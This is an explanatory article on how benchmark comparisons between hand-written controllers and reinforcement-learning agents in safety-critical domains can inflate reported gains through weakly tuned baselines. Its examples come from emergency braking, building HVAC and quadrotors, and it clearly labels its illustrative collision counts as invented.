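# Simple scripted baselines versus learned agents in safety-critical benchmarks

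## Scripted controllers, learned agents and how benchmarks compare them

A controller is the part of a machine that reads sensor measurements and determines what the machine does next: how hard a car brakes, how much power a generator delivers, how fast a drone spins each rotor. Most controllers are either scripted or learned. For a scripted controller, also called rule-based or heuristic, a person writes the decision rules explicitly and leaves at most a few numbers to adjust. A learned agent gets its behaviour from training, usually by adjusting the weights of a neural network, often millions of them. Where a mistake can injure someone or wreck equipment, researchers want to know which kind is safer. They usually test both on a benchmark, a standard set of test situations with a standard score. The baseline is the method that a new one has to beat. Many papers report that a learned agent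 comfortably beat a scripted baseline, but how much such a result means depends on how good the script was and how much work went into it.

### A braking rule with one adjustable number

Automatic emergency braking is a convenient example because the physics fits on one line. A car at speed v that brakes with constant deceleration a needs v²/(2a) metres to stop. At 20 m/s (72 km/h) and 8 m/s², that is 25 m. The simplest scripted controller measures the gap to the obstacle ahead and brakes when

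gap ≤ v²/(2a) + margin.

*Intelligent Momentary Assisted Control for Autonomous Emergency Braking* (Gounis and Bassiliades, 2021) puts this rule at the top of a simulated braking system and sets *a* to the maximum deceleration the tyres can deliver on the road surface. The first term, the stopping distance, adjusts automatically to speed, quadrupling when speed doubles. The margin has no such formula, so someone has to choose a value that covers sensor delay, errors in the measured distance and the time the brakes take to respond.

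A larger margin prevents more collisions but also causes more needless stops, because the car brakes for situations that would have resolved themselves. *Benefit evaluation of V2X-enhanced braking in view obstructed crossing use cases* (2025) points out that the earlier the brake fires, the more likely it is that the situation would have changed anyway. Needless stops are dangerous too, since the driver behind may not react in time. According to *Vision Zero* (2019), manufacturers therefore tune production systems for extremely few false alarms and accept more missed collisions. In the US, eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles* requires a car to stop without touching the vehicle ahead. In a separate test with a steel plate lying on the road, the car must also not brake appreciably harder than its driver does. Carmakers must comply from September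 2029, but Perez (2026) reports in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* that a regulator has proposed waiting until 2031.

Hiratsuka, Takada and Kawano (2026) quantify the trade-off in *GatedVLA with Camera-Based Emergency Braking*. They added a hand-written braking rule to a neural network that drives a simulated car. The rule fires when the gap falls below c²/(2a) plus a fixed margin plus the distance travelled in 0.4 seconds at speed c, where c is the closing speed and a is a trigger value. Lowering a makes the rule fire earlier. They replayed 41 recorded drives that had ended in a frontal crash and 62 that had passed without incident. The four settings below differ only in the margin and the trigger value.

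| Fixed margin | Trigger deceleration | Crashes where the rule braked at least 1 s before impact (of 41) | Clean drives where it braked anyway (of 62) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 m | 4 m/s² | 24 | 15 |
| 2.5 m | 4 m/s² | 29 | 17 |
| 2.5 m | 3 m/s² | 29 | 19 |
| 2.5 m | 2 m/s² | 31 | 23 |

A one-metre change in the margin makes a difference of five crashes out of 41. The team deployed the setting with 2.5 m and 3 m/s², although the 4 m/s² trigger looks slightly better on these two counts. When they let the rule act in simulation, the number of scenes with an at-fault collision fell from 34 to 11 out of 150, averaged over two runs. In the first run, the number of scenes in which another car hit theirs from behind rose from 15 to 25. They acknowledge that the gain may well be smaller elsewhere, because they tuned the thresholds on the same 150 scenes.

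### Training an agent for the same task

In reinforcement learning (RL), an agent learns when to brake instead of following a rule someone wrote. It tries actions in a simulator, receives a number called the reward after each one, and adjusts itself to collect more reward. *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) defines the standard terms: the state is the information the agent has about its situation, the action is what it chooses, and an episode is one run from start to finish. The agent maximises the reward summed over time, so a small loss now can be worth taking if it leads to more reward later.

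Chae, Kang and colleagues (2017), in *Autonomous Braking System via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a reinforcement learning agent to brake for pedestrians. Its state was the car's speed and the pedestrian's relative position over the last five time steps. Every tenth of a second, it chose either no braking or one of three braking strengths, up to 9.8 m/s². An episode ended when the car stopped, hit the pedestrian or passed safely, or when the pedestrian finished crossing.

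The reward took more thought to design. At each step, it subtracted (0.001x² + 0.1) points for every metre per second of speed the agent shed, where x is the distance to the pedestrian in metres. A collision subtracted 100 points, plus a little more at higher speeds. The penalty for slowing by 1 m/s is therefore 2.6 points at 50 m but only 0.2 at 10 m, so the agent learns to wait until it is closer before braking. These weights serve the same purpose as the margin in the script. A person still chooses them by hand, but their effect is harder to predict because testing a new value requires retraining the agent.

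Collisions were so rare during training that the agent at first failed to learn from them. Chae and colleagues fixed this by storing collisions in a separate memory and mixing ten of them into every round of learning, after which the total reward settled at around 2,000 episodes. They then ran 10,000 trials at each of a range of warning times, measured from the pedestrian's first step to the moment of impact. The agent never crashed with 1.5 seconds or more of warning, but it crashed in 18.85% of trials with 1.1 seconds. Chae and colleagues traced the crashes at these short warning times to cases where even full braking could not have prevented a collision. If they are right, a stopping-distance rule could at best have matched the agent's collision record. They argue that rule-based braking cannot handle every real situation, but they report no test against a rule, so it is unknown whether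 one would have matched the agent.

Training also involves luck. A random seed is the number that starts a program's random-number generator, and in RL it determines the network's initial weights, the exploratory actions and the order of the training situations. Two runs that differ only in their seed can produce agents of quite different quality, so careful researchers train several and report the spread. *Advanced Longitudinal Control and Collision Avoidance for High-Risk Edge Cases* (Chen, Gong and Yang, 2025) repeated training with 30 seeds. A script avoids this variation because it isn't trained, but the test situations are often random as well. Bista recommends running both controllers on the same scenario seeds and analysing the differences pair by pair, so that neither wins because it got easier traffic.

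### Controllers between the two ends

Much of engineering practice lies somewhere between a one-line rule and a neural network. The commonest industrial controller is PID control, short for proportional-integral-derivative. It computes the error e between the desired and the actual value, say of a car's speed, and outputs

k_p·e + k_i·∫e dt + k_d·de/dt.

The three terms respond to the present error, the accumulated past error and the current trend, and an engineer sets the three gains k. In the braking system of Gounis and Bassiliades, a PID controller controls the car whenever there is no emergency. Myriad's *Classic Controllers on Pendulum*, a tutorial for a simulation library, shows how much even crude formulas can achieve. All its scores are negative, and higher is better. Random actions average −617 over 50 runs. A script that always pushes at full force against the swing gets −83, and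 a PID controller gets −51 with a gain of 1.0, which the tutorial sets without searching for a better value.

Model predictive control (MPC) needs a mathematical model of the machine. For braking, it would predict what happens over the next two seconds under different brake sequences, pick the sequence with the best score, carry out only its first step, and repeat the process with new measurements. Search applies the same idea to discrete choices, the way a chess program looks ahead through possible moves. Neither requires learning, but both can take far more computation than a small neural network.

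In imitation learning, a network learns to copy the recorded decisions of human drivers, without reward or trial and error. *LaWanle* (2026) describes the method's known weakness. Small errors carry the car into situations that the human driver never encountered, and the errors compound because the network has no decisions to copy there.

The boundary between scripted and learned controllers is blurry in practice. The hand-written brake of Hiratsuka and colleagues relies on a neural network to find the cars in the camera image, so the complete system is a hybrid controller that combines learned parts with explicit rules. A margin fitted by computer to thousands of recorded drives is also learned, in a modest sense. Controllers therefore fall along a range from simple to learned, and a paper that compares its agent only with the simplest rule has tested against only one end of that range.

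### What a benchmark fixes

A benchmark fixes the simulator or test track, the scenarios and the score. *Comfortably Stuck* (2026) calls Bench2Drive the default benchmark for driving systems that run from camera to steering. It has 220 simulated routes, each built around one difficult situation, and measures driving score, success rate, efficiency and comfort. The federal braking standard similarly specifies a dry track of set friction and a lead car that stands still, drives slowly or brakes at a set rate.

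These choices favour some controllers over others. In the challenge that Hiratsuka and colleagues entered, an at-fault collision brings the score for a scene to zero, while being hit from behind only ends the car's progress. Progress beyond 80% of the recorded distance earns nothing. Hiratsuka and colleagues acknowledge that this score penalises early braking only lightly. The mix of scenarios can have the same effect. *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2026) tests a braking rule in two simulated campaigns. In the one where a lead car brakes, the rule missed 75 of 140,292 avoidable collisions, but only 18 trials called for no braking, and the rule braked in four of them. Anyone tuning the rule on that campaign alone could widen its margin with almost no penalty. In the campaign with crossing traffic, 71,497 trials called for no braking.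 The rule braked needlessly in 1.1% of them and missed 24% of the avoidable collisions.

The experimenter chooses the rest: which script serves as the baseline, where its numbers come from, what each controller can sense, how many settings to try for each, and which scenarios and how many seeds to use. Two teams can therefore follow the same benchmark exactly and reach opposite conclusions.

Benchmarks also differ in whether the controller's actions affect what it sees next. In an open-loop test they do not, because the controller receives recorded data and its outputs are compared with what the recorded driver did. In a closed-loop test, the controller's actions, including its mistakes, move the car and change what it sees next. For safety, closed-loop tests are mostly run in a simulator. Some tests combine the two approaches. In *DriveE2E* (2025), the tested car moves freely while all other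 cars follow recorded paths and cannot react to it. The crash counts in the table above are open-loop, since the replayed car did not actually slow down, so they could not have revealed the extra rear-end collisions. The two kinds of test agree better on overall rank than on safety. Across eight driving systems, *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) finds a rank correlation of 0.90 between the total scores on an open-loop and a closed-loop benchmark, but only 0.45 between the open-loop collision measure and closed-loop driving. In *ContinualDrive* (2026), a check on open-loop error would have approved 6 of 12 updates to a driving planner. All six scored below the original planner in closed loop, though some of the differences were too small to rule out chance.

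### Better than what?

A comparison between a learned agent and a script can show whether the agent is better than what people use today, whether it is better than the best script someone could write with the same information, or whether it brings more improvement per unit of effort.

In a study by Chen and colleagues, a car drives between two others and must avoid hitting the one in front when it brakes, without being hit from behind. Across 40,000 simulated runs, with varying braking strengths for the cars in front and behind, the RL agent avoided both collisions in 99% of the cases where that was possible, compared with 36.77% for the scripted baseline. The script brakes at full force once the time to collision with the car in front drops below 1.4 seconds. Chen and colleagues derived this threshold from a 2009 Federal Highway Administration guide and report no tuning of it. A fixed time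 is a poor trigger at high speed because the distance it allows grows in proportion to speed, while stopping distance grows with the square of speed. At the script's deceleration of 7.5 m/s², a car going faster than 21 m/s (about 76 km/h) would always hit a stationary obstacle. The script also ignores the car behind, while the agent receives that car's distance, speed and acceleration.

The result supports a claim about forward-looking rules with a fixed threshold, which may or may not resemble what carmakers install, but it is little evidence about the best script. The paper derives the position that earns the agent the most reward when the outer cars stay a constant distance apart. With equal weights and similar vehicles, this is roughly the midpoint. A PID controller that steers towards that point would use the same information as the agent and take an afternoon to write. Nobody tested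 one, so it might fail where the agent succeeds.

Comparisons should also account for the effort each approach takes. Bista recommends reporting simulator steps, training time, memory and the delay before each decision, and for a script one would have to add the engineers' hours. The work of Hiratsuka and colleagues allows a rough comparison within a single system. Changing the neural network, which meant training it for 38,400 steps on 12 processors, raised the mean score from 0.479 to 0.517, a difference that could be due to chance. The braking rule, tuned by replaying stored detections, raised the score further to 0.599. The evidence for this second gain is stronger, though not overwhelming, and the rule relied on an object detector that someone else had already trained.

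Researchers confuse the three questions partly because they use the word "baseline" for all of them, and partly for convenience. Carmakers rarely publish the settings of their braking systems, so researchers represent current practice with a threshold from a public guide, which is easy to cite and takes minutes to code. They then spend months on their own agent, because their result depends on it, but have little reason to spend a week on the script, since a weak script only makes the reported gain larger. In the abstract, a win over one untuned rule can then read like a win over rules in general. The quickest check is to look up where the script's numbers came from. If they came from a manual, the comparison is at most with current practice.

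## How a weak baseline inflates a reported safety gain

A script whose parameters come from a manual may or may not be close to the best of its kind, and the only way to find out is to tune it. An experimenter can then test the tuned script alongside the original script and the learned agent to measure how much of the reported gain comes from the agent and how much comes from leaving the original script untuned.

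### Splitting the reported gain

Let S be a safety score on which higher is better. A paper that tests an agent against a script reports the difference between their scores. Adding and subtracting the score of a tuned version of the script leaves the total unchanged:

S(agent) − S(script as tested) = [S(agent) − S(tuned script)] + [S(tuned script) − S(script as tested)]

The first bracket is the learned agent's advantage over a well-tuned script. The second is the baseline slack, which is how much the script would improve with further tuning. A paper that tests only the agent and the under-tuned script reports the sum, and further testing of those two controllers cannot separate the parts.

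As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose a team tests three controllers in 1,000 simulated runs each. The braking rule has 50 collisions with a margin copied from a handbook, and 22 with a better margin found by searching on a separate set of runs. An RL agent has 20. Suppose also that all three brake unnecessarily at the same rate, so they can be compared on collisions alone.

| Comparison | Fewer collisions per 1,000 runs (95% interval) | Relative reduction (95% interval) |
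|---|---|---|
| Untuned rule to agent (reported gain) | 30 (14 to 46) | 60% (33% to 76%) |
| Untuned rule to tuned rule (baseline slack) | 28 (12 to 44) | 56% (28% to 73%) |
| Tuned rule to agent (fair comparison) | 2 (11 more to 15 fewer) | 9% (66% more to 50% fewer) |

The intervals in the middle column come from the usual formula for two collision rates p₁ and p₂, each measured in n runs:

p₁ − p₂ ± 1.96 · √[(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / n]

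For the tuned rule and the agent this gives 0.002 ± 0.0126, so the difference is well within chance. The paper would nevertheless report 60% fewer collisions, and its significance test would pass easily. A significance test checks whether luck could explain the gap between two controllers. It cannot reveal that one of them had a badly chosen margin. (The absolute gains add up, 28 + 2 = 30, while the relative ones multiply: 0.44 of the collisions remain after tuning, 0.91 of those remain with the agent, and 0.44 × 0.91 = 0.40.)

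The team would need about 80,000 runs per controller to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between collision rates of 2.2% and 2.0%. Testing both controllers on the same scenarios narrows the interval if they tend to crash in the same ones. If both crashed in 16 of the same scenarios, the interval for the difference would shrink to roughly 2 ± 6 collisions per thousand runs, which still includes zero.

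The split depends on how well both controllers are tuned. "Tuned" only means the best setting found in a limited search, and the agent may also have room to improve if its designers trained it too briefly or with a poor reward. The first bracket is therefore meaningful only under matched tuning, where both controllers get the same objective, data and information, and a stated search budget.

Results from Zhao, Gammulle and Fernando (2026), in *When does deep reinforcement learning pay off in HVAC supervisory control?*, show how much a weak baseline can inflate a reported gain. They simulated the heating, ventilation and air-conditioning of an office in Brisbane. In one of their four problems, the controller decides when to chill a large water tank so that the building can draw on it while electricity is expensive. Over a test week, a simple rule based on the tariff cost 3,583 Australian dollars,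 a tuned rule that limits peak demand cost 3,492, and an RL agent cost 3,437. With only the simple rule as a baseline, the agent would have appeared to save 146 dollars, but the tuned rule saved 91 of those without any learning, and the agent saved only 55 more.

In another of the problems, which involves cooling the building before the expensive hours begin, the agent did worse than a hand-tuned rule. Over three hot days, electricity cost 13.31 dollars with a fixed thermostat setting, 12.56 with the agent and 11.70 with the rule. The agent therefore saved 5.6% compared with the fixed setting but cost 7% more than the rule. These results concern electricity bills rather than collisions, and they come from a single building and one test period per problem. Still, they show that an agent can have a real, publishable gain over one script and lose to another that simply holds the building at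 22 °C while power is cheap and 25 °C while it is expensive.

### Other ways to inflate the figure

Even when the baseline controllers are chosen fairly, the reported gain can depend on the basis of comparison. In *Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections* (2026), the average delay per vehicle is 27.22 seconds with a learned traffic light, 50.69 seconds with fixed-time signals, which follow a preset plan, and 41.52 seconds with actuated signals, which extend or end a green phase when they detect vehicles. The agent therefore reduces delay by 46.3% compared with fixed-time signals, or by 34.4% compared with actuated ones. The gain also looks different depending on whether failures or successes are counted. In the braking illustration, a rise in collision-free runs from 95% to 98% sounds far more modest than 60% fewer collisions, although both describe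 the same result. In the storage problem, Zhao and colleagues measure savings against a plant with no tank. The agent saves 7.8% and the tuned rule 6.3%, so most of the agent's saving comes from having a tank.

Many benchmarks rescale their scores so that a reference controller gets 0 and some ideal gets 100. If the reference is a trivial policy that ignores the situation, almost any sensible controller scores near 100. On Myriad's pendulum task, for example, if random actions (−617) are set to 0 and a raw score of zero is set to 100, the PID controller (−51) gets 92. That looks close to perfect, but the full-force script (−83) gets 87. If the full-force script is set to 0 instead, the PID controller gets 39. Some power-grid competitions similarly assign 0 to a controller that does nothing.

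Picking the best of several training runs inflates the result even if all the runs are equally good. Suppose five seeds each produce an agent with a true collision rate of 2.2%, the same as the tuned rule. In 1,000 test runs, each agent will have 22 collisions on average, with a standard deviation of about 4.6. The lowest of five such counts averages about 17, so a team that reports its best agent would claim nearly a quarter fewer collisions than the rule, even though the agent is no safer. Real seeds differ in quality, which widens the spread. In the storage problem, a second seed saved only 4.0%, well below the tuned rule. Zhao and colleagues report both seeds, and in the pre-cooling problem the second one did better than the one in their headline, so they evidently did not just choose the better result. Choosing the best agent is legitimate if the team selects it on separate validation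 runs and reports its score on fresh ones. The same applies to the script, because the best of fifty margins also looks better than it is on the runs used to choose it.

The last problem is particularly acute for safety, since failures in a good system are rare. The precision of a collision rate depends mainly on the number of collisions observed, and only indirectly on the number of runs. With 20 collisions, the 95% interval extends roughly 44% either way, whether they occurred in a thousand runs or a million. With none, the usual formula breaks down and gives an interval of zero width. A better approach is to ask how high the true rate p could be without making a clean record implausible. The chance of no failures in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

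p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

A hundred runs without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 3%, and a thousand with a rate of up to 0.3%. The pedestrian-braking agent of Chae and colleagues had no collisions in 10,000 trials with 1.5 seconds of warning, so its collision rate under those conditions could still be as high as 0.03%. Showing that a controller fails less than once in a million runs would require three million runs without a failure.

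In a small test, an agent can look safer than a script by chance. Suppose the script crashes in 2 of 50 episodes and the agent in none of its 50. A paper could truthfully write that the agent eliminated collisions in the test, but the one-sided 95% upper bound on the agent's crash rate is 5.8%, higher than the 4% observed for the script. If the two were equally safe and there were two crashes in total, the script would have both about a quarter of the time. The bound also assumes that the test episodes resemble the conditions the controller will face in use. If the simulator never generates a particular hazard, running more episodes gives no evidence about how the controller handles it.

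### How common weak baselines are

The most careful count of weak baselines comes from computational physics. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, reviewed papers that use machine learning to solve the equations of fluid flow faster than standard numerical methods. Of the 82 papers that compared speed, 76 claimed that machine learning was faster. They counted a comparison as fair only if the standard solver was efficient for the problem and the two methods ran at equal accuracy or equal runtime, because a standard solver can also give up accuracy for speed. Sixty of the 76 papers, or 79%, failed at least one of these conditions.

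Both conditions have close counterparts in control. Running a solver at needlessly high accuracy is like leaving a script's margin at a bad value, and choosing an inefficient solver is like choosing the wrong script. McGreivy and Hakim reran ten of the comparisons with stronger baselines, and in seven the standard method beat the machine-learning solver. In one of these, de Lara and Ferrer had reported a speed-up of 22 to 75 times over a solver that represents the flow with polynomials of order 28. McGreivy and Hakim lowered the order to 9, and that change alone made the standard solver 4 to 10 times faster than the learned one. In the other three cases the learned solver kept a much smaller advantage. Its speed-up in the most cited paper of the ten fell from a thousandfold to sevenfold. Across the whole sample, papers with fair baselines tended to report smaller improvements.

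A larger but cruder count covers machine learning on graphs, such as citation networks or molecules. *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* (Ritzert, 2026) used language models to extract 27,723 results from 885 peer-reviewed papers. In 67.1% of the papers, at least one method had a significantly worse score than another paper had already reported for it. In 38.5% of these cases, replacing the low score with the method's best known score would have closed at least half the gap to the best result of any method.

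The 67.1% probably overstates the problem. A paper counts if it has even one low entry, and large result tables have many entries. The best score in the literature is a maximum over many noisy attempts, so a rerun done in good faith will often fall below it. Ritzert did not correct for multiple comparisons, treated any difference as significant when neither paper gave a standard deviation, and acknowledges that the pipeline may sometimes mix incompatible test protocols. The share of individual results that are low is at most 29.6% on any dataset. Ritzert also found lower rates on a group of datasets with a maintained public leaderboard, where researchers can easily look up what a baseline should achieve.

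Neither sample consists of papers on control agents. McGreivy and Hakim excluded control problems, and graph learning is mostly about prediction. There seems to be no published count of how often papers on learned controllers use an untuned script as the baseline. The nearest substitute is Anzalone's *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* (2026), which surveys RL for tasks such as steering particle beams, setting detector thresholds and searching for new theories. Of 50 works with empirical results, 24 compare RL quantitatively with a traditional method, 11 compare it only with people, random search or other RL agents, two compare it with a reference design or known solution, and 13 report no comparison. Among the 24, RL does better in 16, about the same in six and worse in one, and the remaining work has mixed results.

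Accelerator control, the part of the survey closest to safety-critical work, has 22 entries. Ten compare RL with a traditional controller or optimiser, and RL wins all ten, though in two it wins only under some of the conditions tested. RL could simply suit accelerators well, and Anzalone gives plausible reasons, such as fast feedback loops that leave no time for an iterative optimiser. The same results could also arise if researchers tuned only the RL agent or didn't publish the comparisons it lost. The survey's tally does not include tuning effort, so it cannot distinguish these explanations.

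*Lessons learned from field demonstrations of model predictive control and reinforcement learning* (Khabbazi, Pergantis and colleagues, 2025) provides a second partial count, from field tests in buildings. It reviews 104 papers, most of them on MPC. Khabbazi and colleagues judge that 71% used test protocols that may give unreliable savings, and only 9% gave confidence intervals. In 54 of 206 tests, researchers measured the new controller in a real building but only simulated the baseline, the old controller. These tests tended to show larger savings. Khabbazi and colleagues suspect that adjusting the simulated building by hand allows an unconscious bias against the old controller, but they had too few such tests to check the difference statistically. Short tests also showed larger savings. In homes, cost savings averaged 57% in tests of less than a week and 22% in longer ones, possibly because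 the new controller starts with heat that the old one stored in the walls and does not have to replace it.

### Why researchers test against weak scripts

Incentives can explain all of this without any dishonesty. McGreivy and Hakim note that conferences reward novelty and positive results, and that careers in the field depend on machine learning turning out to be useful. In a random sample of abstracts from the same literature that mention experimental results, 220 of 232 mention only positive ones, and none mentions only negative ones. A team whose agent loses to the script will look for a bug, adjust the reward and train again. Once the agent wins, the team stops tuning and has little reason to check whether the script has a bug too, so the reported comparison tends to favour the agent.

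Scripted and learned controllers also tend to come from different communities. For fluid equations, McGreivy and Hakim blame machine-learning researchers' lack of domain expertise, but they also blame numerical analysts for publishing few benchmarks that outsiders could use. Even experienced specialists struggle to predict which solver will be fastest on a given problem. A machine-learning group writing a brake controller probably faces similar difficulties.

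A baseline can also be weak because researchers left its settings at their defaults. *Ten ways to fool the masses with machine learning* (Minhas, Asif and Ben-Hur, 2019), a half-humorous list of bad practices, describes researchers who systematically tune their own model but run competing models with default settings. It also warns against leaving out simple baselines, since a complex model with 97% accuracy is less impressive next to a linear one with 95%. A default that is reasonable for one task can be poor for another. *Leveling the Playing Field* (2025) gives the example of drone controllers whose control gains earlier researchers had set by hand for hovering and then used for following fast trajectories.

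### When a default controller is the right comparison

There is a good argument for testing against the default, because a hospital, grid operator or building manager wants to know whether a new controller would improve on the one already installed. According to *ThermoLLM* (2026), rule-based control is the most common practical baseline in building operation because it is simple and easy to interpret and install. If the installed rules are poorly tuned and nobody is going to tune them, an agent that outperforms them delivers a real benefit. Defaults may also look poor in a benchmark because they serve a goal that the benchmark omits. For example, a braking margin tuned only to prevent crashes would cause more false alarms than carmakers accept.

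The argument holds only if operators run the chosen default. *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* (2026) notes that researchers often compare learned traffic lights mainly with fixed-time control, although actuated control is the prevailing practice. For the traffic light described above, the relevant figure for most operators would then be 34.4% rather than 46.3%.

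It also leaves out a third option, which is to keep the script and tune it. In the braking illustration, a new margin prevents 28 of the 30 avoidable collisions without a neural network to train, verify and maintain. Only preventing the remaining two can justify the extra work the agent requires. Tuning takes work too, especially if every building or junction needs its own settings, and an agent that adapts automatically could achieve the same result with less. But a computer can search for a margin in the same simulator that trains the agent, so the agent often saves less labour than it appears to. Including both the default and a tuned script in a paper helps the operator and the researcher, and adds only one row to the results.

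How widely a rule is used can be a poor guide to how strong a baseline it is. In a third problem, Zhao and colleagues tested two widely used rules that raise the temperature of a building's chilled water when demand is low. Both used slightly more energy than a fixed temperature, although the differences were within the error of the simulation. For problems this small, they recommend computing a near-optimal schedule before training anything. In two of their four problems, that schedule beat the best rule by at most 1.3%, so an agent could improve on the rule by almost nothing. With the water tank, a schedule computed with perfect knowledge of the future saved 17.4%, compared with 6.3% for the carefully tuned rule and 7.8% for the agent. The agent therefore achieved only 13% of the possible improvement over the rule.

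### What a paper should report

*REFORMS* (Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues, 2023) is the most relevant general standard, a checklist of 32 items that 19 researchers from several disciplines agreed on. Four of the items bear directly on weak baselines and chance results. Researchers should state how they selected the model they report, how they tuned its settings, why their baselines are appropriate, and how uncertain their results are. According to the accompanying guidance, a baseline may be weak if researchers did not select it by the same method as their own model.

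The checklist is for studies that use machine learning to support a scientific claim. It formally excludes papers that develop new learning methods, which include many controller benchmarks, though Kapoor and colleagues think parts of it would be useful for those papers too. Checklists can change researchers' habits. After NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, introduced one, the share of submitted papers that included code and data rose from about half in 2018 to more than three quarters in 2019. However, code sharing is easier to verify than tuning effort, and an author can justify a baseline in a sentence without having tuned it.

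Bista recommends tuning baselines as carefully as the methods they are compared with and stating the tuning budget. Anzalone asks for comparisons at an equal number of simulator calls or machine interactions, repeated over several seeds. McGreivy and Hakim want papers to explain the choice of baseline in a separate passage, and suggest that journals accept some studies on the strength of their design, before the results are known. In the braking illustration, following this advice would mean reporting the counts of 50, 22 and 20 with their intervals, the number of margins tried, the number of agents trained, the simulator runs used for each, and the rate of needless stops for all three.

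## Tuning both controllers with equal care: the quadrotor study

The braking example used invented collision counts, but Kunapuli, Welde, Jayaraman and Kumar of the University of Pennsylvania ran a real comparison of this kind on quadrotors, drones with four rotors, in *Leveling the Playing Field*. They took a task on which RL had a reputation for beating scripted control and tuned both controllers on equal terms. They then removed the equal terms one at a time to measure the effect of each.

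The drone has to follow a point that moves along a random looping curve while facing a prescribed direction. It starts up to half a metre off course along each axis and may face the wrong way entirely. A second version of the drone carries a rigid arm whose tip has to follow the curve.

### Eight gains and 275,717 weights

A quadrotor's rotors all push along the drone's own vertical axis, so it can accelerate sideways only by tilting. The scripted controller in the study, known as a geometric controller, handles this with two nested loops. The outer loop computes the acceleration the drone needs:

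a = −K_p(p − p_d) − K_v(v − v_d) + g + a_d

Here p and v are the drone's position and velocity, p_d, v_d and a_d are the position, velocity and acceleration of the moving point, and g is an upward acceleration that offsets gravity. The direction of a determines how the drone must tilt. The inner loop turns the drone to that orientation by applying a similar formula to the errors in orientation and rotation speed. The controller then uses the drone's mass and moments of inertia to convert the results into a thrust and three torques.

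Each loop has two gains per axis, one for the error and one for its rate of change, so the two loops have 12 gains over three axes. Kunapuli and colleagues gave the two horizontal axes the same gains, leaving 8 to tune.

The last term, a_d, is a feedforward term, and the inner loop has similar ones for rotation. These terms let the controller begin a turn when the moving point does, instead of correcting only after the drone has fallen behind. They depend on how the path bends just ahead, which the controller estimates from the next ten points on the path.

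The learned agent is a neural network with three layers of 256 units. Its inputs are the errors in position, orientation, velocity and rotation, the direction of gravity, and the same ten points. Its outputs are also a thrust and three torques. Training ran for 200 million steps across 4,096 parallel simulations and took about half an hour on one graphics processor. The reward, which averages at most 15, falls exponentially with distance from the moving point, with smaller deductions for facing the wrong way and for errors in speed and rotation. The agent became both agile and precise only when the team tightened the distance tolerance in stages during training.

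### Three unequal conditions in earlier papers

In a partial survey of earlier work, Kunapuli and colleagues checked whether each controller had access to the objective, task data and the future trajectory. Four of the surveyed papers compare an RL agent with a scripted controller. In all four, the researchers optimised only the agent for an explicit objective. In two, the scripted controller came from a commercial drone's firmware.

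The other two conditions were unequal in only one of the four papers. In that paper, the agent trained on the kind of trajectory used in the test and was given the path ahead, while the script had neither suitable gains nor complete feedforward terms. In the other three, neither controller had task data or a preview. The abstract describes all three biases as widespread, but the survey supports that only for the first.

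To correct them, the team tuned the eight gains by Bayesian optimisation, an automatic search that chooses each new setting using a statistical model fitted to those already tried. The search maximised the agent's reward on the same random curves, and both controllers received the ten-point preview. The table shows how the drone with the arm performs when one of these conditions is missing.

| Controller | Mean reward over 1,000 trials |
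|---|---|
| Script: gains searched on curves, feedforward | 13.79 |
| Script: gains searched on hovering, feedforward | 13.70 |
| Script: gains set by hand, feedforward | 13.49 |
| Script: gains searched on curves, no feedforward | 11.94 |
| Script: gains searched on curves, integral term instead of feedforward | 11.52 |
| Agent: trained on curves, preview | 13.62 |
| Agent: trained on curves, no preview | 11.56 |

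If the agent had a preview and the script did not, the agent would appear to win by 1.68 points. Adding the feedforward terms improves the script by 1.86, which leaves the agent 0.17 behind. In the earlier equation's terms, the baseline slack is larger than the reported gain. Most of the slack comes from missing information. Searching for better gains adds only 0.30, so a team could tune the eight numbers for weeks and still have a weak baseline. The bias can also favour the script, which would lead by 2.23 points if it had a preview and the agent did not.

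### Results on equal terms

With all three conditions equal, the winner depends on the vehicle.

| Vehicle and measure (1,000 trials) | RL agent | Geometric controller |
|---|---|---|
| Drone: reward | 14.20 | 13.45 |
| Drone: position error | 0.119 m | 0.158 m |
| Drone: heading error | 0.274 rad | 0.483 rad |
| Drone with arm: reward | 13.62 | 13.79 |
| Drone with arm: position error | 0.118 m | 0.136 m |
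| Drone with arm: heading error | 0.487 rad | 0.405 rad |

On the plain drone, the agent is better on every measure and leads by 0.75 ± 0.10 reward points. With the arm, the script leads by 0.17 ± 0.11. These intervals, derived from the paper's standard deviations, cover only variation between test flights. The paper doesn't report variation across training seeds, and retraining the agent could easily erase the 0.17 difference. The script's position error varies more from flight to flight, with a standard deviation of 0.20 m on the plain drone compared with 0.05 m for the agent. For safety, that variation may matter more than the average error, because a single large error can cause a crash.

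Kunapuli and colleagues conclude that geometric control outperforms RL on the reward, but this is true only with the arm. The conference abstract of *Leveling the Playing Field* goes further, calling geometric control "on par or better than RL in most practical settings". The tables better support the paper's more modest claim that the gap is much smaller than earlier work suggested.

The averages don't show how each controller's error changes during a flight. The agent removes most of the initial error quickly but settles slightly off the target. The script takes longer, but its error shrinks to zero. A benchmark with short flights therefore favours the agent, while one with long flights favours the script.

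The team tested speed directly by having the drone with the arm catch thrown balls. With 1.99 seconds to reach the ball, the agent caught 99% and the script 97%. With 1.09 seconds, the agent caught all of them and the script 37%, and with 0.79 seconds the rates were 65% and 30%. The agent observes the tip of the arm, while the script observes the drone's centre of mass. A second agent that observed only the centre of mass caught 75% at 1.09 seconds, so the difference in observations explains less than half of the gap. Kunapuli and colleagues suspect that the nested loops limit how fast the script can react. They also optimised all of these controllers for hovering. Tuning the script's gains for catching might have narrowed the gap, but they did not try it.

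### When the simulator leaves something out

Real rotors take time to change speed and have a maximum speed. The main simulations ignored this, so Kunapuli and colleagues repeated the test with these motor dynamics added. The agent trained without the motor dynamics scored 2.94 out of 15, with a position error of 0.86 m, because it had learned to switch abruptly between extreme commands, which real motors cannot follow. The script tuned without them still scored 12.71. An agent trained with them scored 13.05, again beating the script.

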